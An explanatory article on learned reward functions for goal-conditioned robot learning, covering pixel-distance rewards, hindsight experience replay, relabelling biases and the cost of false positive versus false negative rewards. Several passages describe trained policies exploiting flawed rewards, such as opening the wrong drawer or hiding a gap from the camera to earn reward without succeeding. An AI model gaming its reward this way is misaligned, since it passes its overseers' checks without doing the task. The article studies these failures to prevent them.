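# Learned reward functions for goal-conditioned robot learning and their failure modes

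## Why a robot has to learn its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. A robot arm at a real table has no such rules, so a person or a program has to judge, many thousands of times, whether the arm has done what its user wanted. One approach is to use a separate learned function that compares the robot's camera images with a goal and sets the reward according to how well they match. Researchers have built such functions from networks that compare images, from classifiers that recognise success and, more recently, from vision-language models (networks trained on pictures and text together). All of these functions make mistakes, and a robot trained with one can become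 very good at behaviour that the function wrongly rewards.

### Pushing a red box

In an example task, a robot arm is above a table with a red box on it. The user provides a photograph of the box in a different place, and the arm must push the box there.

The *state* is the full physical condition of the scene: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the position, rotation and speed of the box. The *observation* is the sensor data, here a camera image. An image contains no coordinates, and the arm may hide the box from the camera, so the observation usually contains less information than the state. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and a *rollout* is one recorded attempt from start to end.

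The robot receives a reward after every action. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a simple reward for a simulated version of almost this task. Each step earned −1 if it left the box away from the target and 0 if it left the box at the target. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

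Many algorithms get there through the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With the Q-function in hand the policy is easy: in every state, take the action with the highest value. The values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available there, and E is the average over random outcomes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the box stays at the target once it arrives. If one push can move the box to the target, that push has value 0. From two pushes away the best value is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, from three it is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and from four it is −2.71. The reward is −1 everywhere short of the target, but the Q-values are lower the more pushes remain, so they can guide the arm even when the box is far from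 the target.

In practice, a neural network starts with arbitrary Q-values. The algorithm takes a recorded step (state, action, reward and next state), computes both sides of the equation and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. It keeps these records in a *replay buffer* and reuses them many times. The update doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so attempts by earlier policies can still train the current one. This is *off-policy* learning, and it matters on hardware because every rollout takes real time. When the robot has only a camera, the image replaces s in these formulas. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, call this a simplifying assumption, because it treats one image as containing everything needed to predict what happens next.

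### One policy for many goals

A policy that can only move the box to the position shown in one photograph is of little use. The user will want the box in other positions too, and retraining from scratch for each one would waste most of what the policy has learned about pushing.

Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) addressed the case where the goal keeps changing. Its method, DG-learning, learns a policy that maps a situation and a goal to an action, as Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*. Instead of a reward, it uses DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from situation s to goal g when the first action is a. This number is 0 if s equals g. Otherwise it is 1 plus the expected DG of the best action in the next situation, which is the Bellman equation with steps in place of reward. After each move, the algorithm can update the entries for every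 possible goal, whichever one the machine was pursuing. With changing goals, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

A table of values needs an entry for each combination of situation, action and goal, which is practical on a small grid but not for camera images. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a single trained function that takes state and goal together and returns V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g). Each goal had its own reward, 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise. In a four-room maze, they trained the function only on goals in three of the rooms, and its values still led to goals in the fourth.

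The modern set-up follows from this. A *goal-conditioned* policy takes the goal g as an input, and so does the reward, written r(s, g). For the box, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a goal as reached when the box lay within a fixed tolerance ε of the target position:

r(s, g) = 0 if |g − position of the box| ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

The reward does not depend on the arm's own pose. The physics of pushing is the same for every goal, so a recorded step remains valid under a new goal, provided the reward can be recomputed. Hindsight experience replay relies on this. Reusing steps this way also requires r(s, g) to give sensible values for many pairs of state and goal, including pairs that no user ever asked for.

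### Where the reward would have to come from

The formula above takes one line of code in the simulator because the physics engine already stores the box's coordinates, but no program stores them when the box is on a real table.

Extra sensors can provide the measurements a reward needs. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) list what earlier projects had tried: a motion sensor on a door handle, motion-capture markers on objects, scales under them, and a second robot arm that gripped the object so that the gripper's position revealed the object's. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers had used a thermal camera for pouring. Each setup served one task. A marker gives the position of a rigid box, but a rope or cloth bends everywhere, so every part of it would need a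 sensor. Attaching sensors to food or loose grains is even harder. Most of these setups also stayed in the laboratory, so the robot could not keep learning after it left.

A programmer can instead write the reward by hand, computing it from camera images. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this requires a separate vision system to find the objects, and avoiding such a system is the attraction of learning straight from pixels. Writing the formula is hard even when the objects' positions are known. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project that needed a formula with five fairly complicated terms, carefully weighted against each other, to get one brick stacked on another.

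Training entirely in simulation avoids the problem as long as the simulator is accurate. Andrychowicz and colleagues successfully ran their simulator-trained policies on a physical arm. Lin, Baweja and Held object that accurate simulators are often very hard to build, and that a policy whose reward depends on simulator state cannot improve further in the real world.

The remaining option is for a person to watch the robot and label the states it reaches. The labels would be very accurate, but Singh and colleagues estimate that one training run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, far more than a person would be willing to label. Their method asked the user to label 25 to 75 of them and used a learned classifier for the rest. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) still describes the lack of accurate reward models as a severe limit on reinforcement learning with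 real robots, with people either scoring rollouts by hand or tuning brittle reward formulas through long trial and error.

### Why not just compare the pixels?

The user has already supplied a photograph of the goal, so one option is to reward the robot for reducing the pixel-by-pixel difference between that photograph and the current camera image. This reward needs no extra sensors or training, and it can be computed for any goal.

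A reward that counts how many pixels differ from a photograph of the goal gives the robot little guidance on moving the box. Suppose the red box covers 100 pixels. Until it overlaps the target place, 100 pixels show red where the photograph shows table, and another 100 show table where the photograph shows red. The box accounts for 200 wrong pixels whether it is forty centimetres away or fifteen, so it can move most of the way to the target without improving the reward. Now suppose the arm covers 1,000 pixels and is not in its photographed pose. Moving it into that pose corrects up to 2,000 pixels, ten times as many as moving the box to the target. A policy trained on this reward can therefore learn to copy the arm's pose and leave the box where it is.

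*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) measures this flat stretch by tracking the pixel distance along a successful run in a simulated task. The distance stays at one noisy level until the agent reaches the goal after four seconds. Even then it never drops to zero, since no two images match exactly. Any whole-image comparison risks rewarding the robot for matching the arm's pose, and some learned image representations have the same problem. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) describes a similarity score, computed on a network's internal summary of the image, that gave large weight to matching the robot's position as well as the object's. Even a changed shadow can affect the comparison, because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images, as Nair and colleagues point out.

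How poorly pixel distance works as a reward depends on the scene. Xie and colleagues trained policies to walk up to a named object in a simulated 3D world. Policies rewarded by pixel distance succeeded in 33.0% of trials, compared with 77.8% for those rewarded by a learned success classifier. Pixel distance did relatively well when the task was to lay a simulated rope into a given shape. The rope ended a median distance of 0.54 from its target shape, compared with 0.27 for the classifier and 0.16 for a reward computed from the true rope positions. Xie and colleagues attributed this result to clean images with a fixed background. They did not expect it to carry over to real scenes, where pixel distance had already done badly in their tests with a physical arm.

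### Paying for the wrong thing

So the reward has to come from a *comparator*, a learned function that scores how well a situation or a rollout matches a goal. This score is the learned reward. It is distinct from *true success*, which is whether the box really got there, as established by simulator state, extra sensors or a person. Researchers who train with a learned reward still need to measure true success to find out what the robot has learned to do.

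Lin, Baweja and Held compare the true reward r(s, g), which depends on the state, with a learned proxy that depends only on the current image and the goal image. A *false positive* is a reward given when the goal was not reached. For example, the box may have stopped eight centimetres short while the forearm hides the gap from the camera. A *false negative* is a reward withheld when the goal was reached. For example, the box may be exactly on its mark, but somebody has switched on a lamp and the image no longer resembles the goal photograph. These terms apply to a graded score only once a threshold is set. Without a perfect reading of the state, some errors are bound to occur, and Lin, Baweja and Held found false positives more harmful.

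Counting such errors on recorded rollouts measures the comparator's accuracy only on those rollouts. Training a policy against the comparator changes which rollouts it has to score, because any behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent, including behaviour that was scored too highly. When the policy raises its learned reward through behaviour that does not achieve the goal, this is called *exploitation*. It can happen even if the comparator made few errors on the recorded rollouts.

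In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a reward model built on a vision-language model, to score a simulated arm's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. On rollouts recorded before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Training the policy against Robometer raised true success, measured from simulator state that Robometer never receives, by 10.2 percentage points. But the share of rollouts in which the arm failed the task and opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and left the share of wrong-drawer failures about the same. Most of the failures recorded before training were weak attempts that were easy to score low, so the 85% figure made Robometer seem more reliable than it was. Opening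 the wrong drawer is harder to score correctly because it looks like progress. A reward model might similarly reward a robot for handling a red mug instead of the red box beside it.

Training can also take the policy into situations that are new to the comparator. Singh and colleagues describe policies reaching images unlike any in a classifier's training data, where the classifier's output is wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), who built Robometer, note that deployed reward models often have to score failures from a robot's exploration that lie far from anything in their training set. How accurate the comparator must be depends on its use. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who survey 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, observe that picking the best of several finished rollouts requires only that the comparator rank them correctly, whereas during training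 the policy optimises against the reward.

A robot can fail even when its comparator is good, so the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the reward is at fault. Xie and colleagues found that when their physical arm failed to arrange two objects as asked, about half the failures came from the planner and its video predictions, so a better reward would not have prevented them. In the rope task, the reward was the main problem. On most of the goals where the policy did poorly, it had increased its learned reward, but the rope was still in the wrong shape.

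## Relabelling what the robot achieved as the goal

Even with a perfect reward function, a robot learns little if it never reaches the goal. An untrained arm moves at random, nudges the red box by accident and almost never leaves it at the place in the photograph, so nearly every recorded step has a reward of −1. When good and bad pushes receive the same reward, the Q-function cannot learn to distinguish them. Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by changing the goal after the rollout is over. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and the player can learn from that.

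### How hindsight experience replay works

HER needs a map m from states to goals, chosen so that state s always satisfies the goal m(s). The goal for the box is a position, so m(s) reads off where the box is and ignores the arm. HER also needs a reward function r(s, g) that a program can evaluate for any goal, and an off-policy learning algorithm. Training repeats the following loop:

1. Pick a goal g and a starting state, and run the policy towards g with some random noise added to its actions.
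2. Store every step in the replay buffer together with g and the reward for g.
3. For each step, choose one or more substitute goals. In the simplest version, called "final", the only substitute is m(s_T), where s_T is the last state of the rollout.
4. Recompute the reward of the step for each substitute goal, and store the step again with the new goal and the new reward.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer and update the Q-function and the policy.

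Relabelling leaves the recorded state, action and next state unchanged. They remain valid because the goal affects which push the arm makes but not how far that push moves the box. An off-policy algorithm can therefore learn from the step even if a policy given the substitute goal would have pushed differently.

Suppose the box starts at 0 cm, the user wants it at 40 cm, and the goal counts as reached when the box is within 2 cm of it. The arm moves the box to 25 cm in five actions. Each reward below depends on where the box is after the action.

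| Step | What happens | Box afterwards | Reward for the user's goal (40 cm) | Reward for the "final" goal (25 cm) | Reward for one draw of "future" goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm moves up to the box | 0 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 (goal 10 cm) |
| 2 | The arm pushes | 10 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 (goal 20 cm) |
| 3 | The arm pushes | 20 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 (goal 20 cm) |
| 4 | The gripper slips off during a push | 25 cm | −1 | 0 | 0 (goal 25 cm) |
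| 5 | The arm moves past the box | 25 cm | −1 | 0 | 0 (goal 25 cm) |

The five rewards are identical under the user's goal but differ under the substitute goal of 25 cm, so the Q-function can now learn to assign lower values when more steps remain. The network takes the goal as an input, so part of what it learns about reaching 25 cm carries over to 30 cm and eventually to 40 cm. As the policy improves, the box ends up in places that are harder to reach, so the substitute goals also get harder.

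The last column uses the "future" strategy, which randomly draws k substitute goals for each step from later states in the same rollout. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried "episode", which draws from the whole rollout, and "random", which draws from all the states the robot has reached during training.

### What the experiments found

The clearest demonstration is a bit-flipping task rather than a robot task. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a random target. DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, solved this up to n = 13 (8,192 possible rows). With HER, it solved n = 50 (more than a quadrillion). Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that methods for encouraging exploration wouldn't have rescued plain DQN, because the space is too large to explore. HER can learn without reaching the target by chance, because at least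 half of the rollouts it replays contain a reward other than −1.

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, on three tasks. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, the target was in the air, and half of the training rollouts began with the box already in the gripper. A rollout counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks alone. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped it only a little, and only in sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly.

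Every strategy for choosing substitute goals except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but only "future" did so for sliding, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. Larger values of k gave worse results because too few records in the buffer still had their original goals. HER also helped when the user cared about only one target position, though training on many targets was still faster.

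Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, favour substitute goals that are close to those the user might ask for and that the buffer does not yet cover well. This raised final success and sped up learning in simulated manipulation tasks, though the method suits only tasks in which the object starts outside the region of possible goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid choosing substitutes by using a network that outputs a value for every goal in a finite list, so a single pass updates all of them. With 512 goals in a video-game world, training ran 34% slower than with one goal per step, whereas relabelling each step 512 times would have been a further 264 times slower. The network did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse on easy ones, because it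 has to spread its capacity over every goal. Adding a second network that received the requested goal as an input fixed this. Matthews and colleagues still describe HER as the ubiquitous method where rewards only record success or failure.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the simulator-trained pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in only 2 of 5 attempts because it had trained on exact positions and could not cope with small errors in the estimate. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its inputs, it succeeded in 5 of 5. No learning took place on the real arm. The relabelled rewards all came from the simulator's coordinates, so HER made better use of an existing reward function but did not show how a real robot would get one.

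### Imitating relabelled rollouts

A rollout that left the box at 25 cm is also a demonstration of how to get the box to 25 cm. A policy can copy it without a reward or a Q-function. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method based on this, called goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). After each rollout, the algorithm takes every pair of times t and t + h, and stores the action at time t as the correct one for getting from state s_t to state s_{t+h} in h steps. A rollout of 50 steps gives 1,225 such examples. Supervised training then makes the policy more likely to choose those actions, the improved policy collects new rollouts, and the process repeats.

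GCSL aims to maximise J, the probability that the last state of the rollout is the goal, regardless of how quickly the robot reaches it. Any rollout can therefore serve as a perfect example of how to reach the state it ended in. If the objective penalised each step, the rollout in the table would be a poor demonstration of how to reach 25 cm, because its fifth action achieved nothing. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could in theory learn roundabout routes, though the routes in their tests were fairly direct.

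They also prove a lower bound on J:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

Here J_GCSL is the log-probability that the policy gives to the relabelled actions, T is the number of steps, and C does not depend on the policy. The quantity α is the largest gap between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. With T = 50 the penalty is 9,800α², which exceeds 1, the whole range of J, once α is above about 0.01. The bound therefore guarantees little unless the policy changes in very small steps. A second result is stronger but applies only when every action has a fixed outcome and the data-collecting policy sometimes takes every action. In that case, the policy that imitates best also reaches its goals most often.

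In tests on five simulated tasks, GCSL beat HER with Q-learning by a large margin at pushing an object and manipulating one with a robotic claw. It did slightly worse than PPO, an algorithm that does not relabel, at opening a door. It was less sensitive to the size of the network and the frequency of updates. Its weakness was exploration, which relied on the randomness of the policy's actions.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found the opposite ranking, with Q-learning doing better than imitation on relabelled data. Adding the two together made performance worse. Imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the robot closer to the goal according to the Q-function. They also found that rewards of −1 and 0 worked significantly better than rewards of 0 and 1. Ghosh and colleagues had used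 0 and 1 for their Q-learning comparison, which may account for part of GCSL's lead. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues also show theoretically, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), that imitating relabelled rollouts does not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple change to the method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

Relabelling is better justified when the rollouts come from an expert. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019), Ding, Florensa and colleagues took 20 expert demonstrations and used every later state in each one as an additional goal. This assumes that the expert took the fastest route between any two points on its path. The demonstrations also helped with bottlenecks, such as having to grasp a block before lifting it. HER can be very slow to get through these because it spreads outwards from easy goals.

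### Relabelling as inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that it would have served. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, prove that the best way to relabel a rollout is a calculation of this second type. For a rollout τ and a set of possible tasks ψ, each with its own reward r_ψ, the probability of assigning the rollout to task ψ should be

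q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp( Σ r_ψ(s_t, a_t) − log Z(ψ) )

The term p(ψ) is how common the task is, and the sum is the total reward the rollout would have received on it. The last term, log Z(ψ), is the highest total reward any policy could expect on the task, including a bonus for varied behaviour. Subtracting it corrects for some tasks giving larger rewards than others.

A reward that is 0 throughout, except for minus infinity if the last state is not the goal, recovers HER's "final" strategy. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every goal except the actual last state gets probability zero. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about. It also ignores how long the robot takes to reach the goal, as GCSL's objective does, whereas the reward of −1 per step in HER's experiments penalizes delay.

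The correction term matters when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose rollout A would earn a reward of 10 on an easy task and 1 on a hard one, while rollout B would earn 8 and 4. Relabelling by raw reward would assign both rollouts to the easy task and leave the hard task with no data. If log Z is 9 for the easy task and 2 for the hard one, subtracting it gives A scores of 1 and −1, and B scores of −1 and 2. B is then assigned to the hard task, on which it did unusually well. Eysenbach and colleagues could use this rule to relabel data for tasks that have no goal state, such as running in a given direction, but it still requires the reward function of every task.

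### When luck gets the credit

Relabelling can make a risky action look reliable. Suppose a long push across a wet patch gets the box to a target one time in four and otherwise sends it off the table. HER can select that target as a substitute goal only in rollouts where the box reached it, so the push worked in all of those. Records stored under the original goal still include the falls, but when k is 4 they make up only a fifth of the data. The Q-function therefore overrates the push. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias and describe the resulting policies as inclined to run red lights.

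Blier and Ollivier (2021) showed in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER has no such bias if each action has one fixed outcome and every goal is reachable from every starting state. If outcomes are random, HER can fail badly. In their example, an added action throws the robot to a random place and freezes it there. HER treats this jump as a good way to reach wherever the robot landed, so the robot learns to jump every time.

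USHER corrects the bias by weighting the records. It draws a fraction α of the substitute goals at random from all possible goals and the rest from the rollout's own future. Each record then gets the weight

W = f(g | s, a) / [ α · f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · f(g | s′) ]

where f is the probability that HER would go on to pick g as a substitute, estimated before the outcome of the action (s, a) and after it (s′). For the wet patch, suppose HER picks the target whenever the box arrives there. Then f is 0.25 before the push, 1 after a success and 0 after a fall. With α at 0.5, the mixed data for this target contain 62.5% successes and 37.5% falls. The weights come to 0.4 for a success and 2 for a fall. Multiplying gives 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25 and 0.375 × 2 = 0.75, which are the true odds.

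In a simulated driving task, the HER policy drove through a red light, while the USHER policy waited. When a simulated robot threw a ball with a 50% chance of wind, it succeeded in 75% of trials with USHER and 55% with HER. The two methods did equally well on the ordinary Fetch tasks, where little is random. Schramm and colleagues also tested them on a wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked. In simulation, USHER nearly always succeeded and HER succeeded about half the time. On the physical robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and HER in 4 of 10, which is too few trials to show which is better. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, and its proof assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant to what happens next.

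All the rewards in these examples are correct, and the box did reach the target in each record that HER marks as a success. The error comes from how the records are selected, so checking the rewards one by one would not reveal it.

A related problem occurs when the robot had no effect on the outcome. Suppose the arm misses the box for a whole rollout. The box stays at 0 cm, so "final" makes 0 cm the goal, and every step earns the full reward even though the arm never touched the box. Manela and Biess compare this to a footballer who misses the ball at a penalty kick. The ball's position then depends only on where it started, so the kick deserves no credit. They also add an action to the bit-flipping task that changes nothing and ends the rollout. The substitute goal for this action is always the state the robot was already in, so the relabelled reward is always 0, and the policy may come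 to prefer the action. They filter such records out before training.

### Passing through is not stopping

In the table, the box passed 10 cm on its way to 25 cm. Relabelling can treat 10 cm as an achieved goal, but the arm kept pushing, so the rollout has no action that would leave the box there. Q-learning is partly protected because the reward for the 10 cm goal drops back to −1 once the box moves on, but it still needs other rollouts in which the arm stopped. A policy that imitates the relabelled data can only copy the push that moves the box past 10 cm.

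Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip*, measured how much this matters. They wanted a humanoid robot to move an object any requested distance after learning from a single recorded movement, and used one recording each for carrying, kicking, pushing in a crouch and dragging. In the carrying clip, which covers 1.44 m, the robot puts the object down only at the end. Halfway through, it is still walking with the object in its hands.

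One policy learned to imitate the clips as recorded, and another learned from copies relabelled with the intermediate distances. Relabelling raised the average error in simulation from 0.28 to 0.44 of the clip's full distance. In the dragging task, the robot also fell over in 54% of trials with the policy trained on relabelled clips. The new labels marked half the distance as a goal, but the clips contained no example of letting go there.

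To make the missing examples, their program cuts the clip at an intermediate point and attaches the original ending, so that the robot sets the object down early. The join may be physically impossible, so a controller trained to follow the clip performs the edited version in simulation, and the program discards any run that ends in a fall or strays too far from the reference. It then relabels each remaining run with the place where the object came to rest. A policy trained on these runs had an error of 0.15. Most of the improvement came from the new endings; in a separate comparison, using the achieved distance as the label instead of the intended one reduced the error only from 0.17 to 0.16.

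Hwang and colleagues trained the policies further with reinforcement learning, then tested them on a physical humanoid. For requests of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 times the clip's distance, the object moved an average of 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.04 times that distance, respectively. These averages exclude the 9 of 80 trials in which the robot fell.

### Goals that ask for too much

HER's Fetch experiments used only the object's position as the goal. Many later systems use the whole recorded state instead, so that nobody has to decide in advance which parts of it matter. The robot must then reproduce the whole state, including its elbow angle and gripper opening. A goal photograph has the same drawback because it also fixes the arm's pose.

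Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, observe that a robot that reaches a state has also reached every broader goal that includes it. A state with the box at 25 cm and the gripper at 60 cm satisfies "box at 25 cm, gripper anywhere". Their method attaches to each goal a list q of ones and zeros that marks which of the state's variables count. It measures the remaining distance as

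d_q(s′, g) = (1/‖q‖) · Σ q_i (s′_i − g_i)²

where ‖q‖ is the number of ones. The goal counts as reached when d_q is below a tolerance. If the box is 1 cm off and the gripper 30 cm off, the distance is (1 + 900)/2 = 450.5 when both count, and 1 when only the box counts. During training the method pairs recorded states with many different lists. Afterwards a user can choose the list and change what success means without retraining.

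Tests of this method used fixed datasets of simulated tasks and five learning algorithms. Average success on manipulation tasks rose from 24.5% with whole-state goals to 55.0%. Policies trained only on the variables in the official success test reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides position, success did not change. The method lowered success in some tasks, including a maze for a four-legged robot, where it fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. Goals that specified both a cube's position and its orientation also remained difficult.

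Vélez García and colleagues also trained a network to estimate how many steps remain to the goal and applied it throughout a successful rollout. When the goal specified the whole state, the estimate stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm was not in the specified pose. Used as a reward, this estimate would give a false negative at the moment of success. When the goal specified only the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached its target.

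The method depends on variables that can be switched on and off one at a time, and an image has no such variable for the box. Vélez García and colleagues expect that a visual version would need learned features, object detectors or language instead.

### Why relabelling doesn't teach near misses

The relabelled rewards in the box example all depend on coordinates. A robot with only a camera can still relabel by using a much cruder test of whether two observations are identical. In the version that Ding and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks any step and makes the observation right after it the goal, so the reward is 1 by definition. Without relabelling, this test would almost never give a reward, because a real sensor hardly ever produces exactly the same reading twice.

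A comparator trained on these labels learns very little, because nothing in the data indicates which differences between two images matter. Each success is an image paired with itself, which even a pixel-by-pixel comparison gets right. Every other pair is labelled a failure, so an image with the box exactly on its mark but a lamp newly switched on gets the same label as one with the box eight centimetres short or on the floor.

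Relabelling can produce informative failures when a reliable reward function is available. Matthews and colleagues point out that a walk to the supermarket is also a negative example for "walk to the office". Their algorithm can use it because they assume a reward function that is already correct for every goal. A robot with only a camera has no such function. The comparator is supposed to become one, so its near misses need labels from another source. For example, a person can mark failed rollouts, or a successful rollout can be paired with a written instruction that it plainly did not carry out.

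## Choosing between a strict success test and a graded score

A comparator can be built as a strict success test or a graded score. In the box task, a strict test gives one reward when the box is at the place shown in the photograph and a lower one otherwise. An accurate strict test rewards only what the user wants, but an untrained robot rarely succeeds, so it has very little to learn from. A graded score rises as the box gets closer, which can guide the robot before its first success but also rewards attempts that stop short. The choice depends on which errors do the most damage and whether the robot has another way of finding successes.

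### Why false positives do more damage

Lin and colleagues trained an arm with deliberately wrong rewards to test whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. The arm had to move its gripper to a target point, and the correct reward was positive whenever the gripper was within a set distance of the target. The researchers changed a random share of negative rewards to positive in some training runs, and a random share of positive rewards to negative in others. All runs used DDPG with relabelled goals. The arm still learned the task when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives became more common.

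Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a place that isn't the goal, while a false negative only removes one of the rewards for reaching it. The policy can still learn from other successful observations that are rewarded, although it may learn more slowly or take a longer route.

A strict test gives the robot nothing to learn from if the comparator rejects every success, as it might after somebody switches on a lamp. Missed successes can also be a problem in the system that *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes, where a vision-language model gives the robot one command at a time and a success detector determines when to issue the next. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance badly, probably because the robot moved on from unfinished commands. False negatives had a moderate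 effect, because the next check usually caught the missed success. A real detector may keep missing the same success for a long time, so its false negatives could do more harm than random ones.

### When most attempts fail

Lin and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for their result, because the errors they added were random. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, but a fifth of the failures wrongly earn 1. A failure then earns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, and a success still earns 1. If a fifth of the successes wrongly earn −1 instead, a success earns 0.6 on average, and a failure still earns −1. The gap is 1.6 in both cases, so both kinds of error leave the same average incentive to reach the goal.

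False positives produce far more wrong rewards than false negatives when success is rare, though. If the gripper is at its target in one step out of 100, false positives add about 20 false rewards for every true one, while false negatives remove one true reward in five. The Q-function needs far more data to average out the false positives, and until it does, its maximum over actions favours whichever action happened to receive more false rewards.

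The same arithmetic applies to a comparator that labels each whole rollout a success or a failure. Suppose it rewards 90% of true successes (its *recall*) and 5% of failures (its *false-positive rate*). The table shows the results for 1,000 rollouts as the policy improves.

| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewarded rollouts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
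| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Early in training, about 85% of the rewards go to failures, even though the comparator judges nearly 95% of all rollouts correctly. A stricter threshold might lower recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. At a true success rate of 1%, the comparator would reward 5 successes and about 5 failures in 1,000 rollouts, so half of its rewards would be correct. Giving up many true successes can therefore be worthwhile when success is rare. Equal error rates also produce more false positives than false negatives when success is rare. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) caution in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that their experiment with unequal error rates, on language models learning to program, cannot isolate a general trade-off between precision and recall.

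Even rewards that mostly go to failures can be useful if the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *Rate or Fate?* for language models that learn to write programs from an unreliable automatic check. In their theory, the direction of learning depends only on J, the share of correct answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. Correct answers take over if J is positive and wrong ones if it is negative, so false positives and false negatives count equally. For the robot's comparator, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so by this theory random errors would slow learning without misdirecting it. In practice, false positives were somewhat worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of language models, compares two of Rad and colleagues' results with J at 0.3. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives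 and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with correct rewards.

False positives in a robot's reward are rarely random, because they depend on what the camera sees. If they all occur when the forearm hides a gap between the box and its target, the policy can learn to hide the gap every time, which would earn a reward more reliably than succeeding. How consistently an error is rewarded makes a large difference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), rewarding an error every time ruined a language model's training, but the model did not exploit the same error when it was rewarded half the time.

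Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested reward errors that stay in one place. They trained agents to follow written instructions in three game worlds. One version of the reward function omitted some of the correct rewards, and another added small one-off rewards at wrong locations on the map. The added rewards did more harm than the omissions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were unusually long and had very few rewards, which may exaggerate the effect.

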